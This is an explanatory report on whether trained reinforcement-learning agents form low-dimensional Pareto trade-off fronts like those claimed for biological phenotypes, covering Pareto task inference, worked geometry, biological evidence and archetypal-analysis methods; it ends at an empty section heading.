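# Do trained agents' strategies form low-dimensional trade-off fronts, as biological phenotypes are said to?

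## What the question asks: traits, trade-offs and Pareto fronts

Since the early 2010s, Uri Alon's group at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel has argued that plots of organisms' traits against one another often show simple shapes, and that these shapes result from the tasks the organisms face. On this view, organisms that face two tasks fall on a line, those that face three fill a triangle, and those that face four fill a tetrahedron. Specialists, each as good as possible at one task, sit at the corners.

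Reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from reward by trial and error, also produces populations of differing agents when training is run many times. The question is whether these agents, plotted by their behavior, fall on the same kinds of figures as biological phenotypes are said to, and if so, whether the reason is the same.

### A beak with two uses

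Alon's textbook chapter *Multi-objective optimality in biology* introduces the idea with a bird's beak, which has a measurable length, width, depth and curvature. Each of these measurements is a trait, and the bird's measurable characteristics together make up its phenotype, as opposed to its genes. If each trait has its own axis, the axes define a trait space in which each bird is a point. Four traits give a four-dimensional space, and the same geometry applies with a hundred.

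Now suppose that the bird feeds on both seeds and flowers. Cracking seeds takes a beak shaped like pliers, while getting at pollen or nectar takes one shaped like pincers, so no beak is best at both. A beak's performance is how well it does a task. Performance is plotted in a different diagram, performance space, which has one axis per task. The same bird is a point in each diagram. *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space* (Sheftel, Shoval and colleagues, 2013) also separates performance from fitness, which is roughly the bird's success at leaving descendants. A given beak cracks seeds equally well wherever the bird lives, but that skill contributes more to fitness where flowers are scarce. The paper assumes only that fitness rises when performance at any task rises.

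Four imaginary beaks score (10, 2), (6, 6), (5, 5) and (2, 10) for seeds cracked and flowers emptied per minute. The (6, 6) beak is better than the (5, 5) beak at both tasks, so economists would say that it dominates the (5, 5) beak. None of the other three, (10, 2), (6, 6) and (2, 10), dominates another, because the ones that empty more flowers crack fewer seeds. These three form the Pareto front, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, which is the set of options that nobody can improve at one task without making them worse at another. The best possible beak for a single task is called the archetype for that task.

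With two tasks, a front in performance space can only run from beaks good at seeds to beaks good at flowers, because any beak that another beats at both tasks is excluded by definition. Finding such a front is therefore not a discovery. The biologists' claim is about trait space, where the definition alone guarantees no particular shape, and the best compromises might lie along a winding path or in several unconnected patches. Sheftel and colleagues start from the result that these compromises lie on the straight line between the two archetypes if performance at each task falls off in the same way with distance from that task's archetype.

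To see what lying on that line means, let the ideal seed beak be 12 mm deep and 10 mm long, and the ideal flower beak 4 mm deep and 18 mm long (again, invented figures). The beak halfway between them is 8 mm deep and 14 mm long. A beak a quarter of the way along from the seed end is 10 mm deep and 12 mm long. Both are weighted averages of the archetypes, the halfway beak with weights of ½ and ½, the other with ¾ and ¼. For any number of archetypes $A_1, \dots, A_k$ the general form is

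$$x = \theta_1 A_1 + \theta_2 A_2 + \dots + \theta_k A_k, \qquad \theta_i \ge 0, \quad \theta_1 + \dots + \theta_k = 1,$$

and the set of all points $x$ of this form is the convex hull of the archetypes. For pins in a board, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched round them.

The convex hull of finitely many points is a polytope, which *ParTIpy* (Schäfer, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes as a shape with corners, straight edges and flat faces in any number of dimensions. A simplex is the polytope with the fewest corners for its dimension: a line segment in one dimension, a triangle in two, a tetrahedron in three. A square is a polytope but not a simplex, because it has one more corner than a triangle.

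### A robot with two rewards

In reinforcement learning the individual is an agent, a program that takes in observations, chooses actions and receives a number, the reward, after each action. A common test case is a simulated robot with legs that earns one reward for speed and another for saving energy. In the experiments of *PA2D-MORL* (2026), a method for training agents on several rewards at once, the robot's observations include the position and velocity of its torso and the angles of its joints. Its actions are the torques, or turning forces, that it applies at those joints. At each time step it collects

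$$r_{\text{speed}} = v + r_{\text{alive}}, \qquad r_{\text{energy}} = -\sum_i a_i^2 + r_{\text{alive}} + C,$$

where $v$ is forward speed, $a_i$ is the action at joint $i$, $r_{\text{alive}}$ is a bonus that both rewards share, and $C$ is a constant. Running fast takes strong torques, and strong torques lower the energy reward through the squared term.

The agent's rule for choosing actions given what it observes is its policy. For robots like these the policy is usually a neural network, and its behaviour depends on thousands of adjustable numbers, the network's weights. The return of a policy $\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect by following it, usually with later rewards counting for less:

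$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \, r_i(t)\right].$$

Here $r_i(t)$ is the reward for task $i$ at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance events, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, a number just below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

With two rewards, each policy has two returns, which place it in performance space as the two scores placed each beak. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give a practical reason for wanting more than one policy from the front: fast movement may suit a robot with plenty of energy, and careful movement one that is running low. A common way to aim for a particular compromise is to weight the rewards, say 0.7 for speed and 0.3 for energy, and train the agent on the weighted sum.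 Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *MO-Playground*, describe extreme policies that save energy by keeping the robot completely still and so, like archetypes, are the best possible at one task and useless at the other.

Machine-learning researchers call the undominated policies the Pareto set and use "Pareto front" only for their returns, whereas biologists use "Pareto front" for both the phenotypes and their performance. An agent's phenotype consists of traits measured from its behaviour, such as stride length, torso height or the share of time it spends with both feet off the ground. The network's weights are closer to a genotype, since two networks with different weights can produce similar gaits.

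Agents may differ because their trainers varied the reward, the simulated environment, the order of tasks or the network's architecture. The trainers may also have changed only the random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator and so fixes the network's initial weights and the chance events of training. Anything trainers vary between runs is a training condition, and the agents from many runs make up a population.

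Researchers rarely publish populations of this kind. In *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*, Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers train with several seeds but report only the best agent or the average, which hides the spread of behaviour that a biologist would want to see. No one appears to have applied the biologists' full analysis to a population of trained agents either. Govoni and colleagues treat trade-offs as one of several sources of individual differences. Another is chance, since an agent that gets a bad result the first time it tries an option may avoid that option afterwards and never get the experience that would correct its estimate.

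### Few dimensions, corners and competing tasks

Saying that a population of agents "falls on a trade-off front" means that the agents vary in few dimensions, that they fill a shape with distinct corners, and that the corners exist because tasks compete. The first claim can be true without the second, and the second without the third.

Suppose a researcher measures ten traits in each of a thousand robots and finds that all ten depend linearly on two underlying numbers. The points then lie on a plane in the ten-dimensional trait space. The population is low-dimensional, meaning that it can be described with far fewer numbers than the researcher measured. But if the points scatter equally in every direction around their average, they form a round cloud on that plane, dense in the middle and thin at the edge, with no corners. The researcher can still draw a triangle around the cloud, but the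 triangle fits equally well when turned to any angle, so the position of its corners carries no information about the robots.

Real corners can have causes other than competing tasks. If the researcher records what share of its time each robot spends walking, standing and turning, and the robots do nothing else, the shares add up to 100 per cent. Every robot must then lie inside a triangle with corners at "always walks", "always stands" and "always turns". Robots with random, untrained networks would lie inside the same triangle, even though they perform no task well. Mechanical limits have a similar effect. If the average bend of the knee and of the hip can vary independently, each between two stops, a varied population will fill a rectangle, and a researcher who assumed that corners were specialists would wrongly infer four tasks.

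A shape in trait space is a Pareto front only if it results from competition between tasks, which trait measurements alone cannot establish. Researchers also have to measure performance and check that the agents near a corner are the best at some task. This is easier with trained agents than with organisms. Biologists usually do not know the tasks in advance, as Alon admits in *Multi-objective optimality in biology*, and even when they can guess the tasks, they can rarely score every phenotype on each one. A trainer who wrote the reward functions can compute every agent's return on all of them.

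Tasks can also compete without producing a shape with straight edges. Sheftel and colleagues find that when performance at two tasks depends mainly on different traits, the edges generally bend, though mildly in most cases. The absence of a perfect triangle is therefore weak evidence against a trade-off.

### Why the answer matters for AI safety

AI safety researchers want to know what goals training can give an agent, where a goal is whatever the agent's behaviour consistently brings about across situations, including ones that never came up in training. The reward does not determine the goal. For example, a robot rewarded for reaching a lamp that always stood by the north wall may have learned to reach lamps or to go north. Its return in training is the same either way, so the difference shows only when someone moves the lamp.

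Alon's group has a procedure for a similar problem in animals, called Pareto task inference (ParTI). They fit a polytope to the trait data, find the organisms nearest each corner, and ask what those organisms are good at. If the corners of an agent population matched goals, a developer could train many agents under varied conditions, fit the shape in the same way, and get a short list of possible goals. Three corners would give three candidate goals, and the agents in between would be mixtures of them.

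That hope depends on the claim about competing tasks, since the other two claims would hold for many shapes whose corners don't correspond to goals. If a corner existed only because a third of the agents were trained from the same starting network, the list of goals would include a trait those agents share because of their common origin. Even a corner that does come from a trade-off marks a task that mattered in training, which can differ from the agent's goal, as the example of the robot with the lamp shows.

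### The main positions

Alon and his colleagues hold that trade-offs between tasks create the shapes. Biologists still work on that assumption. For example, software that Schäfer and colleagues published in June 2026 applies it to data on millions of cells.

Their critics hold that shared ancestry and analysts' choices can produce the same shapes without any trade-off. Edelaar (2013), in *Comment on "Evolutionary Trade-Offs, Pareto Optimality, and the Geometry of Phenotype Space"*, objected that the statistical test treats organisms as independent data points, which related organisms may well not be. Sun and Zhang (2021), in *Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference*, added that population structure and flexible analysis can lead to false detections. Adler, Tendler and colleagues (2021), in *Controls for Phylogeny and Robust Analysis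 in Pareto Task Inference*, call the criticisms "baseless". For agents, the counterpart of shared ancestry is a common starting network or a shared earlier stage of training.

Research on robots suggests another possibility, that agents form separate clusters rather than a continuous front. Xu, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control*, found that their best policies fell into separate families in the space of network weights, and that different families produced different gaits. A simulated two-legged walker had four such families. In performance space, however, each family covered an unbroken stretch of the front. Janwani and colleagues train a single network that turns any weighting of the rewards into a policy, which gives a continuous range of policies. The gaps that Xu and colleagues saw may therefore come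 from their training method rather than from the tasks.

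## The case that trade-offs confine phenotypes to simple shapes

Biologists who plot animals by shape have long noticed that most of trait space is empty. *Evolutionary Trade-Offs, Pareto Optimality, and the Geometry of Phenotype Space* (Shoval, Sheftel and colleagues, 2012) offers an explanation for both the empty space and the shape of the region that organisms fill. Selection removes any phenotype that another one beats at every task. Under certain assumptions, the phenotypes that survive are exactly the weighted averages of the archetypes, which are the phenotypes that perform best at each individual task.

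The argument makes four assumptions:

- Fitness rises whenever performance at any task rises and performance at the others stays the same.
- Each task has a single best phenotype, its archetype.
- Performance at a task falls with distance from its archetype, and one measure of distance serves for all the tasks.
- Natural selection has had enough time, and enough genetic variation to work on, to remove the phenotypes that others outperform.

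The measure of distance must be the same for every task, but it need not be Euclidean. For example, a millimetre of beak depth may count for as much as three millimetres of length. Performance may also fall steeply with distance for one task and gently for another. The importance of each task can vary too, so a bird that lives mostly on seeds and one that lives mostly on flowers should end up at different points on the same line.

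### Why two tasks give a line

Suppose an organism has two traits, and the archetypes for its two tasks lie at (0, 0) and (4, 0). A phenotype at (1, 2) is about 2.24 from the first archetype and 3.61 from the second. The phenotype (1, 0), on the line between the archetypes, is 1 from the first and 3 from the second. Since (1, 0) is closer to both archetypes, it performs both tasks better and has higher fitness, whatever the relative importance of the tasks.

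The same step works for any phenotype off the line. By Pythagoras' theorem, its squared distance to each archetype is the squared distance along the line plus the square of its height above the line. Dropping it onto the line removes the height, which brings it closer to both archetypes. If it lands beyond the end of the segment, as (−1, 2) does, the nearer archetype beats it. In this case, (0, 0) is at distances of 0 and 4 from the two archetypes, while (−1, 2) is at distances of √5 and √29.

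No phenotype on the segment beats another. Their distances to the two archetypes add up to 4, and no point has a smaller total, so a phenotype on the segment can move closer to one archetype only by moving away from the other. The segment is therefore the whole Pareto front. The same argument works with more than two traits, so phenotypes with a hundred traits should still fall on a single line.

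### More tasks, and what the weights mean

With $k$ tasks the front is the convex hull of the $k$ archetypes. If a phenotype lies outside the hull, a flat wall fits between it and the archetypes, and a short step straight towards the wall brings it closer to all of them at once. For a phenotype inside the hull, $x = \sum_i \theta_i A_i$, and any other phenotype $y$, some algebra gives

$$\sum_i \theta_i \lVert y - A_i \rVert^2 = \sum_i \theta_i \lVert x - A_i \rVert^2 + \lVert y - x \rVert^2 .$$

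The weighted average of the squared distances is larger for $y$ than for $x$, so $y$ must be farther than $x$ from at least one archetype, which means no phenotype can beat $x$ at everything. The mathematics is older than its use in biology. In *Topology of Pareto sets of strongly convex problems*, Hamada, Hayano and colleagues (2019) trace the result for ordinary distance to a 1967 paper by Harold Kuhn on the best place for a facility that serves several sites.

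The weights $\theta_i$ come from asking where fitness $F$ stops changing as the traits change. Writing $P_i$ for performance at task $i$ and $D_i$ for the squared distance from its archetype, Shoval and colleagues find

$$\theta_i = \frac{g_i}{\sum_j g_j}, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial P_i} \left| \frac{dP_i}{dD_i} \right| .$$

The first factor in $g_i$ is the task's importance to fitness, and the second is how sharply performance at the task drops as the phenotype moves away from the archetype. Suppose the two tasks in the example above matter equally, but performance at task 1 drops three times as fast. Then the weights are ¾ and ¼, and the best phenotype is (1, 0), which is much nearer to archetype 1. A phenotype's position on the front therefore does not directly give the importance of its tasks. But if the performance functions stay the same, making a task more important always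 moves the best phenotype towards that task's archetype.

The theorem also doesn't determine how densely organisms fill the shape, because a point where the slope of fitness is zero can be a minimum. Let fitness be the sum of two performances that each equal 1 at their archetype and decline along a bell curve, $P_i = e^{-D_i/2\sigma^2}$, with the archetypes 4 apart as before. With a narrow curve, $\sigma = 1$, the phenotype halfway between them has a fitness of 0.27, while a specialist has just over 1. With a wide curve, $\sigma = 4$, the halfway phenotype has 1.76 and the specialist 1.61. Depending on the width of the curve, the same two tasks can therefore produce two separate clumps of specialists or a continuous line with generalists in the middle.

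An organism with fifty tasks should fill a shape with fifty corners, but the reported shapes have few. Shoval and colleagues answer that a task produces a visible corner only if it strongly affects fitness and its archetype lies far from the others, and that an organism is unlikely to have many tasks that meet both conditions. This is a judgement about organisms that the theorem does not imply.

Counting tasks by corners is harder when separate sets of traits serve separate tasks. If a bird's beak is used for two feeding tasks and its toes for walking and grasping, the beak traits fall on one line and the toe traits on another. An analyst who pools all the traits will find a four-sided figure, because every kind of beak can go with every kind of toe. Each corner then stands for a pair of specialities, one for the beak and one for the toes.

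### When tasks depend on different traits

The assumption that all tasks share one measure of distance is the hardest of the four to defend. It is reasonable to describe performance by distance from an archetype, because almost any smooth function falls off with the square of some distance near its peak. But each task has its own performance function, and so its own distance. Beak depth, for example, may matter a lot for cracking seeds and hardly at all for reaching nectar.

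To see what this does to the front, place the archetypes at (0, 0) and (4, 2) and let the squared distances be

$$D_1 = x^2 + 4y^2, \qquad D_2 = 4(x-4)^2 + (y-2)^2 .$$

Task 1 now depends mainly on $y$ and task 2 mainly on $x$. If performance falls in proportion to these squared distances and the tasks count equally, the best phenotype has the smallest $D_1 + D_2$. The derivative with respect to $x$ is zero when $2x + 8(x-4) = 0$, so $x = 3.2$. The derivative with respect to $y$ is zero when $8y + 2(y-2) = 0$, so $y = 0.4$.

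The straight line between the archetypes passes well above (3.2, 0.4), at (3.2, 1.6). The best phenotype on the line is (2.72, 1.36), where $D_1$ is 14.8 and $D_2$ is 7.0. At (3.2, 0.4) they are only 10.9 and 5.1, so the phenotype off the line does better at both tasks. This is because its $x$ is near the value that suits task 2 and its $y$ is near the value that suits task 1. Other weightings of the tasks give (2, 0.12) and (3.76, 1), so the front runs almost flat from the first archetype and then climbs steeply to the second.

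Sheftel and colleagues proved that, with two traits, a front of this kind is always a piece of a hyperbola or, in special cases, a straight line. How far it bends depends on the performance contours, the curves that join phenotypes with equal performance. These are circles if both traits matter equally and ellipses if they do not. They conclude that large deviations from a straight line require very elongated ellipses. Shoval and colleagues had earlier computed the front for 100,000 random pairs of ellipses and found an average deviation of 6.6 per cent. When they allowed ellipses up to a hundred times as long as wide, and drew elongated ones more often, the average rose to 21 per cent.

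These averages describe randomly drawn ellipses, and nobody knows whether the contours for real beaks or wings resemble them. In the worked case each ellipse is only twice as long as it is wide, but because the two lie crosswise, the front strays from the line by 24 per cent of the distance between the archetypes.

With three tasks and two traits, the front is a region bounded by three hyperbolas. It usually looks like a triangle with curved sides, but if some ellipses are very elongated, the sides cross and divide it into as many as four parts. Hamada and colleagues independently confirmed the general picture. Every phenotype on the front minimises some weighted sum of the squared distances, so the front is a continuous image of the simplex of possible weights. For $k$ tasks, it is therefore connected and has at most $k-1$ dimensions. It is a proper curved simplex only if a further condition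 holds, which they say is hard to check for the biological model. If the condition fails, different weights can give the same phenotype and the shape can fold onto itself.

Unequal distances also make missing traits a problem. Under the original assumptions, a biologist who measures only some of the relevant traits will usually still see the right shape, because a straight-sided triangle projected onto fewer dimensions is still a triangle. A curved surface in many dimensions can have a complicated projection. The choice of scale matters too. *Multi-objective optimality in biology* points out that rodents' teeth fall on a straight line when biologists plot their areas, but would fall on a curve if they plotted lengths. The corners remain after such changes of scale, so they are a better sign of a trade-off than straight edges are.

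Sheftel and colleagues finally dropped the assumption that performance depends on distance from an archetype, and let it vary in any continuous way. They could then prove only that every phenotype on the front performs task 1 at least as well as archetype 2 does, and task 2 at least as well as archetype 1 does. A phenotype that did task 1 worse than archetype 2 would lose to archetype 2 at both tasks. This bound confines the front to a region around the archetypes, but that region can be large. In the worked case it includes (2, −2), which is far from the front. The front may also break into unconnected pieces, and Sheftel and colleagues leave open whether it must have few dimensions.

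### Triangles and lines in animals and bacteria

Shoval and colleagues looked for the predicted shapes in data that other biologists had collected for other purposes. In the table, the t-ratio is the area of the smallest triangle around the data divided by the area of the data's convex hull, so a perfect triangle scores 1. For comparison, they generated 10,000 artificial data sets by drawing each trait independently of the other. The p-value is the share of these that fit the shape better than the real data did.

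| Organisms | Traits | Sample | Shape | t-ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin's ground finches | Lengths of wing, lower leg and bill; depth and width of bill | Island averages for six species | Triangle | 1.07 | below 0.0001 |
| Leaf-cutter ants | Head width; relative length of the poison sac, which makes the trail scent | Individual ants from one nest | Triangle | 1.09 | below 0.0001 |
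| Microbats | Body mass; wing aspect ratio (how long and narrow the wing is) | 108 species | Triangle | 1.13 | below 0.03 |
| *E. coli* bacteria | Activity of the 200 promoters (DNA switches for genes) that varied most | Successive time points in four growth conditions | Line | none | below 0.0001 |

The finches are the most persuasive of the four cases. Two combinations of the five measurements, roughly body size and beak shape, account for 99 per cent of the variation, so the birds lie almost exactly on a plane, where they fill a triangle. The large ground finch, which eats large hard seeds, is at one corner; the small ground finch, which eats small seeds, is at another; and the cactus finch, which eats nectar and pollen from cacti, is at the third. The medium ground finch lies between the corners and has a mixed diet, as the theory predicts. Field biologists had recorded the diets separately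 from the measurements, so the diets are an independent check on the triangle.

Among the ants, small workers with small poison sacs tend the nest's garden and its young. Medium-sized workers with relatively large sacs forage outside, where they need to mark trails, and the largest ants are soldiers. The generalists that fall between these types look wasteful, since a colony could raise only the three kinds of specialist. The textbook chapter reports one explanation from ant researchers, which is that a nest under attack has no time to raise more soldiers but can call on generalists at once.

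The evidence for the bat triangle is weaker. One corner depends on a single extreme species, and removing that species can raise the p-value. Shoval and colleagues reply that all four species nearest that corner hunt insects high above the vegetation, which is very rare among the other species in the data. Sheftel and colleagues later fitted a curved triangle to data on the same bats, adjusting the curve by hand.

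In *E. coli*, the genes whose activity varied fell into two main groups, one for growth and one for surviving stress. In fresh medium, growth genes accounted for most of the bacteria's promoter activity. As the food ran out, activity shifted along a line towards the survival genes, and the line was nearly the same in all four growth conditions. The line is partly a result of arithmetic, as with the robots' shares of time, because the researchers expressed each gene's activity as a share of the total, so a larger share for one group leaves less for the other.

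For the bacteria, biologists also know a mechanism. Two proteins called sigma factors compete for the enzyme that reads genes. One directs it to growth genes and the other to stress genes. The fraction of the enzyme bound to the stress factor determines the bacterium's position on the line, so a cell in new conditions has only one number to adjust.

The four cases would be weak evidence for trade-offs if organisms could not develop outside the shapes. Shoval and colleagues point to breeding experiments on *Bicyclus* butterflies, in which selection readily produced wings off the line that natural populations follow. The textbook chapter adds that when biologists disturbed the development of rodents' teeth, most of the altered teeth stayed near the line on which rodent species lie, but some landed far from it. The empty parts of trait space are therefore reachable, at least in these animals.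 The fact that most of the altered teeth stayed near the line is equally consistent with a limit on development and with the group's view that development itself evolved to follow the front.

### An atlas of human cells

In the largest test so far, *Pareto optimality reveals an atlas of cellular archetypes*, Crowley, Alon and Quake (2026) analysed gene activity in 309,193 human cells from 14 donors and 24 tissues. Two liver cells from the same person have the same genes but use them to different degrees, and sequencing the RNA in single cells shows how active each gene is in each cell. The researchers tested for a simplex separately in each of 440 data sets, one for each combination of donor, tissue and cell type, so that differences between people or organs could not create the shape.

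They found a significant fit in 247 of the 440. In 82 of 110 cell types, at least half of the donors had a significant fit, and they expect about seven of those 82 to be false positives. The fitted simplexes had 864 corners in total, and at every corner some genes were significantly more active in the nearest cells than in the rest.

That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the corners are extremes of gene activity, where some genes would be expected to be unusually active. Similar corners also recurred in different people and organs, which is more impressive. Macrophages, immune cells that live in every tissue, had four recurring archetypes. Crowley and colleagues interpret these as corresponding to four jobs: showing fragments of invaders to other immune cells, maintaining tissue, driving inflammation, and moving quickly into damaged tissue to begin repair. They inferred these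 jobs from lists of active genes and did not measure how well any cell did them. They also say they have not identified what causes the trade-offs.

Crowley and colleagues argue that the theory does not depend on natural selection. Any process that removes inferior phenotypes should leave a front, and in a body the immune system might do so by killing inefficient cells. But they overstate the result when they write that their only assumption is that fitness rises with performance, and that the best phenotypes must then be weighted averages of the archetypes. In the worked case above, fitness rises with performance at both tasks, yet the best phenotype, (3.2, 0.4), is not a weighted average of (0, 0) and (4, 2). The straight-sided shapes they tested for also require the tasks to share a measure of distance.

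### Chronic pain and learning from punishment

One recent application is close to reinforcement learning, because one corner of its shape corresponds to the task of learning from bad outcomes. In *Chronic pain is linked to a resting-state neural archetype*, Scarlatti, Dormegny-Jeanjean and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of people at rest and measured how much of the activity belonged to each of 19 networks of brain regions. They proposed that each person's mixture of networks is a compromise between ways of thinking, and that people at the extremes are more prone to certain disorders.

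In 892 young adults from the general population, the mixtures filled a triangle (p = 0.030). People near one corner did better at a game that required learning from punishments when to hold back, mainly because they made fewer wrong responses. People near another corner scored higher on conscientiousness. No behavioural measure stood out at the third corner, and only weak correlations support the suggestion that it represents impulsivity.

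Patients with back pain lay closer to the punishment-learning corner than the general population did. The researchers then fitted a triangle to the 106 patients alone. The fit was again significant (p = 0.0028), and the corners involved similar brain networks. Patients near the punishment-learning corner reported more severe pain. Scarlatti and colleagues suggest that people who learn quickly from punishment also learn quickly to avoid movements that hurt, and that this avoidance can make pain last.

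The agreement between the two triangles is good evidence that the pattern is stable, though it is not wholly independent because the researchers had defined the 19 networks from both groups' scans together. The link to pain is less secure. The researchers scanned each person only once, so the data cannot show whether a strong response to punishment leads to chronic pain or chronic pain changes the brain. Patients with depression did not differ from the general population in the main analysis, which suggested that the effect was specific to pain. But when the researchers repeated the analysis without one type of image correction, these patients also lay closer to the punishment-learning corner.

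The theory does not obviously apply here either. Natural selection acts over generations, whereas a person's way of coping with punishment may also come from experience. If the triangle does reflect a trade-off, learning during a lifetime may have produced part of it, which would make the case even more like that of agents that learn their behaviour through reward.

### What would refute the theory

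Shoval and colleagues accept that Pareto optimality may not explain every line or triangle, and they name three observations that would rule it out in a particular case.

Three results would count against the theory. The first is a generalist that outdoes a specialist at the specialist's own task. The theory says the phenotype at the large-seed corner of the triangle is the best at cracking large seeds, so it would be contradicted if medium ground finches, from the middle of the triangle, cracked them better than large ground finches did. The second is a mutant that performs every task better than the existing phenotypes, which would show that those phenotypes were never on the front. The third would come from a laboratory experiment in which researchers start with a mutant that is worse than the normal organism at every task and keep its descendants in conditions that require all the tasks.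 Given enough genetic variation, the descendants should move towards the front. If they did not, the theory would be wrong for that organism.

To look for a superior generalist or mutant, researchers need to measure performance, which is much easier than measuring fitness. But the studies of finches, ants, bats and cells inferred the tasks from diet, behaviour or active genes and did not score individuals on them. The punishment game in the pain study comes closest to a direct test, and people near the corner performed better in it.

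A failed test would not always refute the theory. Shoval and colleagues note that if a generalist scores surprisingly high, the reason may just be that the biologists guessed the wrong tasks. The biologists could then propose new tasks and keep the theory, so the test is decisive only if they commit to the tasks before measuring performance.

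## How archetypes are found in data

The triangles in the last section came from fitting a shape to measurements. The usual way to fit one is archetypal analysis, a statistical method that predates the evolutionary theory by eighteen years and does not refer to tasks or selection. Cutler and Breiman developed it in *Archetypal Analysis* (1994) while working on air pollution. Computer models of ozone took about 24 hours to simulate a single day, so researchers could simulate only a few days and wanted those days to represent all the others.

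### Seven animals and three corners

Suppose a biologist measures two traits in seven animals and gets the points (0, 0), (6, 0), (0, 6), (4, 1), (1, 4), (1, 1) and (2, 2). These form a table $X$ with one row per animal and one column per trait. The biologist chooses a number of archetypes, $K$, and the method finds two tables of weights, $B$ and $A$, such that

$$Z = BX, \qquad X \approx AZ .$$

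Each row of $B$ gives an archetype as a mixture of animals, and each row of $A$ gives an animal as a mixture of archetypes. No weight may be negative, and the weights in each row must add up to one. The archetypes, which are the rows of $Z$, therefore lie inside the convex hull of the data, and the reconstructed animals lie inside the polytope whose corners are the archetypes. Among all permitted weights, the method looks for those that minimise the total squared distance between the animals and their reconstructions:

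$$\text{RSS} = \sum_{n} \Big\lVert x_n - \sum_{k} a_{nk}\, z_k \Big\rVert^2 .$$

With three archetypes, the best corners are (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6). All seven animals lie inside that triangle, so the error is zero. For the animal at (4, 1), only the corner (6, 0) contributes to the first trait, so that corner has weight 4/6. Only (0, 6) contributes to the second trait, so it has weight 1/6. The remaining 1/6 goes to (0, 0).

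With two archetypes, the best corners are about (4.4, 0) and (0, 4.4), and no animal sits at either. The corner at (4.4, 0) is a mixture of 74 per cent (6, 0) and 26 per cent (0, 0), because moving the line between the corners inwards reduces the error for animals near the origin. Adding a third archetype moves these two out to (6, 0) and (0, 6). An analyst cannot find archetypes one at a time, because each addition can move the others.

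Principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means are more common methods, and they describe the same animals differently. PCA finds the directions in which the data vary most. K-means divides the data into a chosen number of clusters and represents each cluster by its average.

| Method | Fit to the seven animals | Description of the animal at (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Archetypal analysis, three archetypes | Corners at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6) | Weights of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 |
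| PCA | Average of (2, 2); directions (1, −1) and (1, 1) | 1.5 steps from the average along (1, −1) and 0.5 along (1, 1) |
| k-means, three clusters | Centres at (1, 1), (5, 0.5) and (0.5, 5) | Member of the cluster centred at (5, 0.5) |

PCA is efficient, since the direction (1, −1) alone accounts for 75 per cent of the variation, but it doesn't limit how far a point can go in any direction. Three steps along (1, −1) from the average lead to (5, −1), which is impossible if the traits are lengths. Cutler and Breiman found this problem when they studied six head measurements from 200 Swiss soldiers. Some of the patterns that PCA found had a negative distance between two points on the head.

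The k-means centres are possible animals, but average ones. The generalist at (2, 2) is an equal mixture of the three archetypes, yet k-means puts it in the same cluster as the specialist at (0, 0). In *Learning Extremal Representations with Deep Archetypal Analysis*, Keller, Samarin and colleagues (2020) show the difference on a classic set of iris measurements. For *Iris virginica*, the k-means centre has sepals 6.8 cm long, and the archetype has sepals 7.8 cm long. They consider clustering the more natural choice if the data form separate groups.

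The same contrast appears in data on computer game players. In *A Comparison of Methods for Player Clustering via Behavioral Telemetry*, Drachen, Thurau and colleagues (2014) recorded the levels of 70,014 characters in the online game *World of Warcraft* on each of 2,555 days. PCA produced profiles in which characters lost levels, which the game does not allow. The k-means profiles were possible but resembled one another. Archetypal analysis gave more varied profiles that were easier to name, such as a player who rises through the levels extremely fast, and it could describe another player as 90 per cent that type. Drachen and colleagues wanted profiles that game designers could use, and profiles can serve that purpose well even if the players do not fill a polytope.

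### Searching for the best corners

Finding the best $A$ and $B$ together is hard because the error depends on their product and can have many local minima, which are solutions that no small change improves. If one table is fixed, finding the other is a standard problem in which every local minimum has the lowest possible error. Cutler and Breiman's algorithm therefore alternates between two steps. It fixes the archetypes and finds the best weights for every animal, then fixes those weights and adjusts the archetypes one at a time.

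Suppose the search starts with archetypes at (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4). The animal at (6, 0) lies outside this triangle, and the nearest point inside is the corner (4, 1), so the algorithm puts all of the animal's weight on that corner. To reduce the error, it then moves the corner toward the animal, to about (4.9, 0.5). Further rounds move it closer and closer to (6, 0).

Mørup and Hansen (2010), in *Archetypal Analysis for Machine Learning*, made the method practical for large data sets. For each half of the problem, their algorithm takes a short step in the direction that reduces the error, rather than solving that half exactly. It then sets any negative weights to zero and rescales the rows to sum to one. This version is called principal convex hull analysis (PCHA) because the fitted polytope approximates the convex hull of the data with only a few corners.

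Neither version is guaranteed to find the best solution. Cutler and Breiman ran theirs on the soldiers' head measurements from 500 random starting points. With two archetypes it always reached the best solution, but got stuck in a local minimum in 27 per cent of runs with three archetypes, 51 per cent with four and 73 per cent with five. Analysts therefore repeat the search from many starting points and keep the result with the smallest error. They can also choose starting points that are far apart. Mørup and Hansen pick each new one to have the largest total distance from those already chosen. A newer method, AA++, picks points at random, with a higher probability for those far outside the convex hull of the earlier choices.

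Schäfer and colleagues tested such combinations for their ParTIpy software on 21 sets of gene-activity data, each from a single type of cell. PCHA with AA++ gave the best balance of accuracy and speed. They also tried fitting the shape to a coreset, a small weighted sample of the data. For sets of more than 100,000 cells, fitting to a sample of 1 to 10 per cent usually explained at least 99 per cent as much variation as fitting to the full data, in about a quarter of the time. With a 10 per cent sample, fitting six archetypes to a million cells took between 45 and 105 seconds on average, depending on the data set. On three data sets, the archetypes also closely matched those from the older ParTI software. These benchmarks show that the software is fast and consistent, but not whether the corners correspond to tasks.

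### Missing specialists and stray points

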